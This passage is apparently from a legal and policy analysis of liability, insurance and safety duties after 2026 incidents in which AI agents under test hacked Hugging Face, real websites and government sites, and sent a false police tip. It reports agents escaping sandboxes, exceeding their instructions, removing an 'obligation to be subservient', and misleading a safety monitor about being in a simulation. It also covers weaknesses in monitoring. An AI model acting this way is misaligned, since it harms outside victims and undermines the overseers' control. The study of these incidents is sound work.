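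The letter does not bind OpenAI, but it makes any later deletion of records harder for the company to explain. The third demand has a drawback, because developers use tests of hacking skill to find out whether a model is dangerous before customers get it. A long halt to these tests would be sensible only if OpenAI also delayed releasing the models it could not test.

Alabama went further. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August that the state was investigating whether OpenAI had broken its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, another general consumer law. Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, covering among other things:

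- everyone at OpenAI who was involved in the intrusion or the tests that led to it
- how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, and what safety measures it had in place
- all the damage and loss that anyone suffered
- every other incident in which an OpenAI model entered a system without permission
- notes that agents left for later versions of themselves
- every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing

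These requests are far broader than the inquiry by METR and Redwood. They would cover the evidence that matters most in a negligence case, including who was worried and what managers did about it. But the last request partly conflicts with the demand to protect whistleblowers, because OpenAI's lawyers would have to list the company's internal critics to answer it.

Alabama may find it harder than California to sue over what it learns. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face is based in Alabama, so the state would probably have to show that OpenAI misled consumers there.

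### The suits over ChatGPT

By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, the Associated Press reported. The states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint has ten counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is also suing Altman personally. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar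 IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York served a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states eleven days after Florida sued. Fortune (2026) describes the coalition's inquiry as being about the safety of the chatbot's users.

Consumer law fits the ChatGPT suits better than it fits the Hugging Face attack, because ChatGPT was on sale and the people hurt were often OpenAI's own users, who may have read its promises about the product. But the states will have more trouble proving causation than California will in its case over the attack. OpenAI can argue that a ChatGPT user was already ill, while nobody disputes that its agents carried out the attack. Rulings in the ChatGPT suits may still affect California's case, particularly if a Florida judge decides whether software can be a public nuisance. Another state's decision would not bind a California court, however.

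### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October over recent safety incidents. It has not announced a case against either company.

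The FTC would face some of the same questions as California. To prove deception, it must show that a statement was misleading and mattered to consumers. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. People whose private data the agents copied could hardly have avoided the copying, but the FTC would have to show that their injury was substantial.

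Unlike California, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of these rules. It usually negotiates an order instead and seeks fines if the company breaks it. These orders often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. They also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to make its data security reasonable without specifying what that involved. An order requiring OpenAI to test its models "safely" would probably fail for the same reason, but one requiring it to disconnect hacking tests from the internet could survive.

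## Dividing the loss among developer, tester, deployer, user and insurer

When several parties help to cause a loss, a court must decide each one's share of the blame and whether the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. No court is known to have done this for a break-in by an AI agent. The best material for predicting how a court might do so comes from Irregular, the outside evaluator in Anthropic's four cases.

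### The outside evaluator

Irregular built the test environment, chose the fictional target's name and left the internet connection on. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't match a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain.

Other Irregular customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test, after a similar coincidence of names. Meta blamed its incident on a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Irregular replied that Meta's incident resulted from the problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

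Irregular attributes that problem to a single evaluation scenario. That explanation fits the attacks on the website with the matching name, but Anthropic reported that its three July incidents each came from a different scenario. The connection was evidently open in more than one exercise, which seems to reflect worse on Irregular than one badly chosen name would.

Irregular controlled the environment, but the instructions that told Claude it had no internet access were, in Anthropic's words, "our evaluation prompt". Anthropic therefore vouched for something it had evidently not verified. The developers also knew their own models best and had agreed to run them without the usual filters.

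Either company could have prevented the attacks. Anthropic accepts that both should have checked the internet connection more carefully and read more of the logs. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that logs of a hacking test are always full of suspicious activity. That is a reasonable excuse for missing an attack in progress, but not for leaving the connection open. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt called keeping models off the internet during tests a matter of "basic control measures". Anthropic also did little monitoring of its own. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, and it has since conceded that its security work had overlooked third-party evaluations "above all".

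On the connection alone, a jury might well blame Irregular more than Anthropic. The models' recklessness would shift much of the fault back.

Anthropic might have to pay for Irregular's carelessness in any case. American law doesn't normally make a company liable for an independent contractor's mistakes, but California and many other states make an exception for work that is especially risky without particular precautions, such as demolition. A hacking test with the filters off seems to fit that exception. The victim could then claim Irregular's share of the damages from Anthropic without proving that Anthropic itself did anything wrong.

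The UK AI Security Institute would probably bear a larger share of any loss from its own test, because it deliberately gave the agents internet access and did not tell them how they could use it. OpenAI attributes two of the 19 events in that test to GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. If this reuse had caused a loss, a court might have had to divide the blame among a government body and two rival developers.

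### The software maker and the host

JFrog's share of the loss at Hugging Face would probably be small. Nobody had known about the flaws in its package manager, and a software maker is careless only if reasonable testing would have found them. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) points out that OpenAI was running its own copy of the software, which takes the customer more effort to monitor and update. OpenAI had also given many of its research workloads the same password to that copy, according to its technical report. JFrog would be in a weaker position if it had known about a flaw and been slow to fix it, or had sold the product as a barrier for containing hostile agents.

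Modal, the cloud host that the agents used on the way, has an even better defence. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that a customer had published an access point with no login, which let anyone on the internet run code in that customer's sandboxes. Any fault therefore probably lies with the customer rather than Modal.

A court can divide fault among these parties only if someone can trace how the harm passed from one to the next. Lowenstein's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a law firm's note, highlights how complex the forensic work becomes when an agent crosses several organisations' systems. A victim may know only that an attack came through a cloud host, when the developer is two steps further back.

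### A business that deploys an agent

A business can't escape responsibility for its AI system by treating it as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

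The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, does not bind other courts, and concerns a company's statements to its own customer. A supplier whose accounts an agent has entered has not dealt with the deployer's chatbot and would have to prove a different kind of negligence. But the basic point should still apply, because the deployer chose to use the agent.

In the earlier invented example, a property manager's bookkeeping agent logged in to a supplier's accounts with a password found online. The manager decided which accounts the agent could reach and whether a person had to approve its actions. As the clerk's employer, the manager would also be liable for the clerk's careless instruction to get the refund "whatever it takes". The developer decided, through training, how readily the agent would use a stranger's password. If the manager had told the agent to use only the company's own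 logins and the agent had ignored this, most of the fault would shift to the developer. If the manager had switched off an approval step, much of the fault would shift back to the manager.

### A consumer whose agent buys, emails or posts

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) put nearly all of this risk on the user. The terms make people who use OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, responsible for what the agents do and the content they share on the user's behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do, and raise payment errors with their bank or payment provider. Anthropic's consumer terms similarly make users responsible for all activity under their accounts.

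Most US states let automated agents make binding contracts even if no person reviewed the deal. A consumer whose agent orders 40 chairs instead of four may therefore have to rely on the shop's returns policy for a refund. Federal law generally limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the bank could argue that the customer authorised the purchase by giving the agent the card. The law is less clear when the agent has broken an express instruction, such as a spending limit.

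Emails and posts are different because they can hurt people who have no contract with anyone involved. If an agent posts a false accusation, the person it names could try to sue both the user and OpenAI. The user could still argue that they had taken reasonable care, and OpenAI's terms can't remove that defence. The oversight the terms expect is also somewhat unrealistic, because reading every email before it goes out removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

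### What the contracts cover

The developers' promises to their business customers mostly concern intellectual property infringement, which played no part in the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's liability, for claims that a customer's authorised use infringes intellectual property. OpenAI gives a similar indemnity for what its models produce, but not for beta services. Google and Microsoft announced comparable promises in 2023. These promises would not help a business whose agent had broken into a supplier's accounts.

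Some terms are harsher. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, which apply to shops that supply product listings, cap the company's total liability at $1,000. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3, a model that anyone can download, offers users no indemnity and requires them to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model.

| Terms | Developer covers | Customer covers | Limit on developer's liability |
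| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: business customers | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to its inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; no limit on indemnities |
| OpenAI: service terms | Intellectual property claims, for some business services | Responsibility for the actions of Dots | In separate agreements |
| OpenAI: merchants | — | Indemnity to OpenAI | $1,000 |
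| Meta: Llama 3 licence (2024) | Nothing | Claims arising from its use or distribution of the model | No liability for lost profits or indirect losses |

Anthropic would have a weak argument that its customers must indemnify it for a break-in by an agent. It could say that everything an agent does starts with a customer's input, but the terms exclude claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law, and California courts usually require explicit wording before they make one company pay for another's active negligence.

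The cap on Anthropic's liability to its customers matters more. Suppose a business pays Anthropic $30,000 a year and its AI agent does $2 million of damage to a supplier (both figures are invented). If the supplier collects from the business, the business can probably recover no more than $30,000 from Anthropic, even if Anthropic was mostly at fault. If the supplier sues Anthropic instead, the cap doesn't apply, because the supplier never agreed to it. Who finally bears the loss may therefore depend on whom the supplier sues.

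A contract can't bind an outside victim, just as two drivers can't agree to limit what a pedestrian may claim. The case is harder when the victim is also a customer. Anthropic's cap covers damages "arising out of or related to these Terms", but a customer that Claude hacked during a test could reasonably argue that the test had nothing to do with its subscription.

### A $10 million loss

Suppose a test goes wrong and costs an outside company $10 million, and a court finds the developer 60% at fault, the evaluator 30% and the maker of the sandbox software 10%. Suppose also that the evaluator can pay only $1 million of its $3 million share.

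Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from any of the three, and whoever pays then tries to recover the others' shares. Under separate (or "several") liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim bears whatever the evaluator can't pay of its share.

| Rule and contract | Victim collects | Developer's final cost | Evaluator's final cost | Software maker's final cost |
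| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint liability, no indemnity | $10 million | $8 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Separate liability, no indemnity | $8 million | $6 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Separate liability, developer indemnifies evaluator | $10 million | $9 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Separate liability, evaluator indemnifies developer | About $7.3 million | About $5.3 million | $1 million | $1 million |

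The first row assumes that the developer absorbs the missing $2 million. California courts would normally split that amount between the two solvent defendants in proportion to their fault, so the developer would pay about $7.7 million in total and the software maker about $1.3 million.

The last row shows how an indemnity can hurt someone who never signed it. The evaluator owes $3 million to the victim and $6 million to the developer but has only $1 million. If the two creditors share it in proportion to what each is owed, the victim gets about $333,000 instead of the full $1 million. Under joint liability, the same indemnity would not reduce what the victim recovers.

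California law distinguishes a promise to cover someone's liability from a promise to repay what they have paid. If a developer gives an evaluator only the second kind of indemnity and the evaluator has no money, the indemnity would not help the victim, because the evaluator would never make the payment that triggers it.

California applies joint liability to economic losses and separate liability to harms such as distress. A hacked company's losses are nearly all economic, so the first row would usually apply, provided negligence law compensates those losses at all. Many other states have moved wholly or partly to separate liability, mainly because joint liability can make a defendant pay far more than its share of the fault. Here, the software maker could initially have to pay all $10 million for a tenth of the fault. If the victim had been 20% to blame, for example because it left passwords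 exposed, its claim would normally start from $8 million.

Irregular is better able to pay than the invented evaluator. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery, so it could probably pay $3 million but not a share of the losses from a disaster. In their accounts of the incidents, none of the companies said who had agreed to pay if a test harmed an outsider.

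### Insurance

An ordinary business liability policy would probably not pay for a break-in like those of 2026. These policies mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property, and the standard American wording does not treat electronic data as physical property. Insurers have been narrowing them further. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, under which some management and professional liability policies would cover almost no claims involving AI.

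Cyber insurance is more useful to a victim because it can pay for investigating an attack and restoring systems. The insurer may then sue whoever caused the loss. If Hugging Face had such a policy and claimed on it, its insurer might be able to pursue OpenAI even though Hugging Face has decided not to.

The developer's own cover would more likely be a policy for professional mistakes. California law lets insurers cover negligence but not wilful acts, so a plaintiff who proved that a developer knowingly let its agents hack someone might be unable to collect from the insurer. OpenAI could pay without insurance, but a small evaluator might not be able to.

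A few insurers now write policies specifically for AI. The Canadian company Armilla began offering cover for errors by AI systems through Lloyd's of London in 2025. An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links its insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard. This approach suits a business deploying a finished product, because the insurer can test what it is insuring. A research prototype that runs without filters and will be obsolete in months would be much harder to price.

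Frontier developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once, since thousands of customers may be using the same model when it fails. Irregular's tests were a small example, because problems at that one evaluator led to incidents for three developers.

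#### Compulsory cover and an industry pool

Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would help victims when the developer or evaluator could not otherwise pay them, and insurers might require better sandboxes. But compulsory insurance is useful only if insurers are willing to sell it with a coverage limit that at least roughly reflects the danger.

The American nuclear industry dealt with a similar problem by pooling liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor's operator must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute afterwards, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the industry's liability ends and Congress decides what to do. In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for AI catastrophes, with compulsory insurance and strict,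 limited liability that falls only on the developer.

A pool would give developers a financial reason to care about each other's safety. But there are only a handful of frontier developers to share the losses, compared with more than 90 American nuclear reactors. In a hypothetical pool of six developers, each carrying $1 billion of insurance and owing up to $2 billion more after any member's accident, up to $13 billion would be available per accident. That would cover a data breach but only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. The payments might also bankrupt the smallest member after a competitor's accident.

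The limit on liability would also be politically difficult. According to Tucker, Treasury Secretary Bessent told lawmakers in September that he opposed a "liability exemption" for AI labs and said they were asking for one. A nuclear-style cap would be only a partial exemption, but it would leave the public exposed to the largest losses.

### Should the developer bear the whole loss?

Many countries make a nuclear plant's operator solely liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. The case for making AI developers solely liable is strongest for harm caused in testing, because the developer decides whether to run the test, which filters to remove and which evaluator to hire. It can also set the evaluator's working rules. Anthropic, for example, now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the sandbox is closed before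 each evaluation and to monitor the model during it. Under sole liability, a victim would have to find only one defendant, usually the one with the most money, and would not have to establish which party misunderstood the other about internet access.

Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This statement describes how its engineers are working and is not an offer to pay for Irregular's mistakes.

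The main objection is that other parties can sometimes prevent the harm more easily. Irregular was best placed to notice that its network was open, and it would have less reason to look if Anthropic always paid. Deployers would be a bigger problem, because a property manager could give an agent every password in the office and leave the developer to pay for any harm. Developers might also let fewer outsiders test their models, which would remove an independent check on safety. Making developers pay for everyone's mistakes would give them even more reason not to look for dangers, the problem Ramakrishnan sees in liability generally.

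When a test causes harm, the victim should probably be able to collect everything from the developer, which could then recover the evaluator's and software maker's shares from them. The victim gets paid quickly, and the evaluator still has a reason to check the connection. Released products need a different rule, because the deployer chooses what the agent can reach and should stay directly liable to the people it harms. Under either rule, a developer that hires an evaluator with little money may never recover the evaluator's share, so it should ask to see the evaluator's insurance before handing over a model.

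## What a developer must do after an incident

After an incident, US law may require a developer to report it, preserve evidence and follow its own published safety rules, but it sets few requirements for what the developer must fix before resuming work. Most of the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made after July 2026 were ones they had promised or thought sensible.

### Following a published safety framework

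Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with its own safety framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. An incident doesn't trigger an earlier review, so a developer whose agents attack a third party soon after one review might have no duty to conduct another for nearly a year. The EU's Code of Practice is better on this point because its signatories agree to reassess their frameworks early if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

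The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Codex was the first model OpenAI placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

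OpenAI said its framework required the safeguards only for a model able to work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and staff judgement to conclude that the model lacked this autonomy. Midas countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

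OpenAI may have read the rule correctly, but its timing is hard to defend. A developer that interprets an unclear rule on the day it releases a model has a strong incentive to choose the interpretation that allows the release. OpenAI could have published the clarification beforehand, as Midas argued, and doing so would have taken almost no effort. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating, and there is no public sign that it pursued the matter.

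The Hugging Face attack raises the same problem one level up, at "critical", where OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development. For hacking, this level meant roughly that a model could attack well-defended targets on its own, given only a general goal. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts thought the attack showed OpenAI's models had reached that level. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical threshold. If the July prototype had already reached the critical level, OpenAI probably broke its framework. Otherwise, the framework allowed a test that ended with agents on 41 of another company's servers, and OpenAI needed a better one.

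OpenAI seems to have accepted the second point. In an August statement quoted by the AI blog thezvi, it said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This is welcome, but California can't use SB 53 to enforce a rule that a developer has left out of its framework. After an incident, a developer should therefore write its new rules into the framework. Doing so will reduce its flexibility and give future plaintiffs a stricter standard to quote.

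Ziosi and colleagues say the level of detail in these frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. The Codex dispute is a good reason for more detail, at least about which test result triggers which safeguard.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page voluntary accord. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

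1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

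The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

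Both December deadlines are for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. A company could therefore meet both before its auditor has read any logs. The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor would assess the controls, but according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor will "monitor model safety". An auditor who helps run the monitoring cannot independently judge whether it works.

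A good audit would need wider access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, which set the dates and excluded its own safeguards. It should also cover tests built by outside firms, since all four of Anthropic's break-ins began in such a test.

#### If a company does not comply

The accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord leaves room to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

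The task force's October warning to developers sounded tougher than the accord. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the warning followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

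The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), could enforce the accord indirectly. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor and never did might have misled consumers, but the FTC normally could not fine it for a first violation. For now, a company that ignored the accord would mostly risk embarrassment, the president's anger and a stronger case for legislation.

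### What the developers did and what it cost

Anthropic announced in October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

OpenAI stopped or slowed work several times. In July it took a misaligned internal model offline to build new safeguards, a decision thezvi praised in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. In August it paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that this model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised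 behaviour. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was also persistent, but persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent.

| Step | What it prevents | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing live internet access from internal evaluations (Anthropic) | A model under test reaching strangers' systems | Less realistic tests of any job that involves the web |
| Pausing training or internal work (OpenAI) | More harm while the cause is unknown | Delay, including to safety research on the same model |
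| Holding back a release (OpenAI) | Harm by customers' agents | Lost sales; no protection against the developer's own tests |
| Stronger safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI) | An attack that continues for days before anyone notices | Engineering time, computing power and false alarms |
| Publishing reports of misaligned behaviour (OpenAI) | Other developers missing the same fault in their own models | Staff time, and evidence for plaintiffs |

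Cutting off the internet is the most reliable of these steps because it still works if the model misbehaves, but it also has the largest effect on what a test can measure. A developer can give an agent saved copies of websites, but these can't take orders or respond to forms. The model may notice and decide that nothing it does matters, which is close to how Claude came to attack real companies. Testers would then learn little about how it behaves on the real web. Anthropic was right to take this step as an emergency measure, but if it became a permanent rule, customers would discover some problems that testers could have found first. As a compromise, developers could let models reach a short list of sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

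OpenAI said its tighter security for training and tests had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. False alarms also take up staff time. In an invented example, a monitor watches 100,000 runs, ten of which turn dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless runs, so staff get about 109 alarms, of which 100 are false. At an hour each, one person could check them all in less than three weeks, which is a small burden compared with a break-in. The greater danger is that after dozens of false alarms, staff start dismissing them without checking.

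Monitoring can also come too late. OpenAI sells developers access to models with a similar safeguard. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that this safeguard reviews a model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for approval. OpenAI warns that the safeguard can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions. A monitor that lags by a few minutes could still have stopped most of the Hugging Face attack, which went on for days. It could not have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because sending the tip took only one form.

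OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, published in September, covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses it. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one of the first six cases, in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Such reports don't prevent incidents by themselves, but other developers can then search their own logs for similar behaviour, as Anthropic did in July after OpenAI's announcement.

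### Deciding whether to resume

OpenAI said in September that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That is a statement about OpenAI's state of mind, and an outsider can't check it. A useful condition would specify the evidence:

| Before resuming | Convincing evidence | A failure in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Establish the cause | Staff can reproduce the failure and show that the fix stops it | OpenAI closed the escape routes it knew about and restarted on 7 July; the agents escaped the next day |
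| Check similar environments | A list of every test that shares the evaluator, software or model, and an attempt to reach the internet from inside each one | Problems at Irregular led to incidents for three developers |
| Show that monitoring would catch a repeat | Alarms that sound in time on the incident's logs and on new staged attacks | One of Anthropic's new monitors took Claude's claims about a simulation at face value |
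| Tell the affected parties | A dated record of each notice and reply | The Philadelphia police waited 81 days |
| Give someone the authority to stop the run | A named person on duty, and a timed drill | On 27 June, on-call staff advised that a suspicious test need not be stopped |

When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, it could have shown very little of this.

The first item is the hardest to satisfy. Anthropic never found a single root cause in training, and it would be unreasonable to ban testing until someone fully explains why a model is reckless. If the cause remains unclear, the developer should have to show that the sandbox contains the model even when it tries to escape. Staged attacks also matter because a monitor that recognises July's logs may detect only behaviour that resembles them.

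Telling victims before restarting is partly a courtesy, but it can also help the developer trace what its agents did, as happened with Hugging Face. If a developer makes serious efforts to reach a victim and fails, it should record those efforts and restart anyway. Otherwise, one abandoned website could delay the restart indefinitely.

The person who can stop a run shouldn't also be responsible for delivering its results on time. A board committee is too slow to stop a run but is well suited to deciding whether to restart. OpenAI had its Safety and Security Committee oversee the review in July, and the accord would give all six companies a committee that could do the same. Such a committee could let work resume in stages, starting with short runs on disconnected machines. California sued partly to have a judge impose changes on OpenAI's tests, but until a court or regulator does so, the developer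 decides whether to restart.

### Repairing harm that money does not cover

A hacked company usually needs help long before a court could award it damages. Besides listing the stolen credentials, the developer should give the victim the logs that concern it, remove any private data the agents posted in public, and offer to lend engineers, though some victims, especially competitors, won't want them. The owner of a vandalised wiki may just want the 18,000 messages removed, and a police force that received a false tip needs a clear statement that it was false.

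The victim will want the developer to delete any data the AI system copied, but the developer may have a legal duty to preserve it as evidence. A reasonable solution is to delete all working copies and leave one sealed copy with an outside firm until any lawsuit is over. The developer should also promise not to train models on the stolen material. This is easy to overlook because transcripts of the attack are useful for training monitors but may contain the victim's private code.

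Clément Delangue requested $100 million of computing power, arguing that an unprecedented attack "deserves an unprecedented response", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI doesn't owe Hugging Face this as compensation, because most of it would benefit people the agents didn't affect. It would still be good for OpenAI to fund it, because the next victim may be a small organisation that can't investigate 17,000 events by itself.

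### The proposed safety pact

On 4 September, the legislators behind the three state frontier AI laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading companies to jointly negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing (MAP) Framework that third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes the three as saying that the framework would not replace government action, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

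The best argument for a pact is that a company that is cautious alone risks falling behind. When OpenAI paused training in September, nothing obliged its competitors to pause too. If every leading developer had to meet the same conditions before restarting, none would lose ground by being careful. The White House accord, signed less than four weeks later, commits its signatories to meet regularly and set safety standards, but it sets no common pace and leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

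Competitors that agree to slow down together may also break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from agreeing to restrict output. Shared sandbox rules would be much safer legally than a shared training timetable. A pact among American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

Darren Kimura objected to OpenAI's proposals for SB 53, arguing that costly duties protect large firms from small ones. His objection applies more strongly to a pact whose rules the large firms would write. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. Both points can be true, depending on the duty. Checking that a connection is closed, naming someone who can stop a run and telling victims promptly cost so little that every developer should do all three. Continuous monitoring and outside audits are expensive, so a pact could require them according to how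 dangerous a test is. Company size is a poor guide, because a start-up that runs a hacking test with the filters off can do a lot of damage.

A pact could also discourage hard testing. If verifiers counted every incident equally, a developer could get the best record by never testing its models' hacking skills. Verifiers should instead count harm that reaches outsiders, and treat bad behaviour inside a sealed sandbox as a useful result. They should also require demanding tests before each release, so that no developer can keep its record clean by running easy ones.
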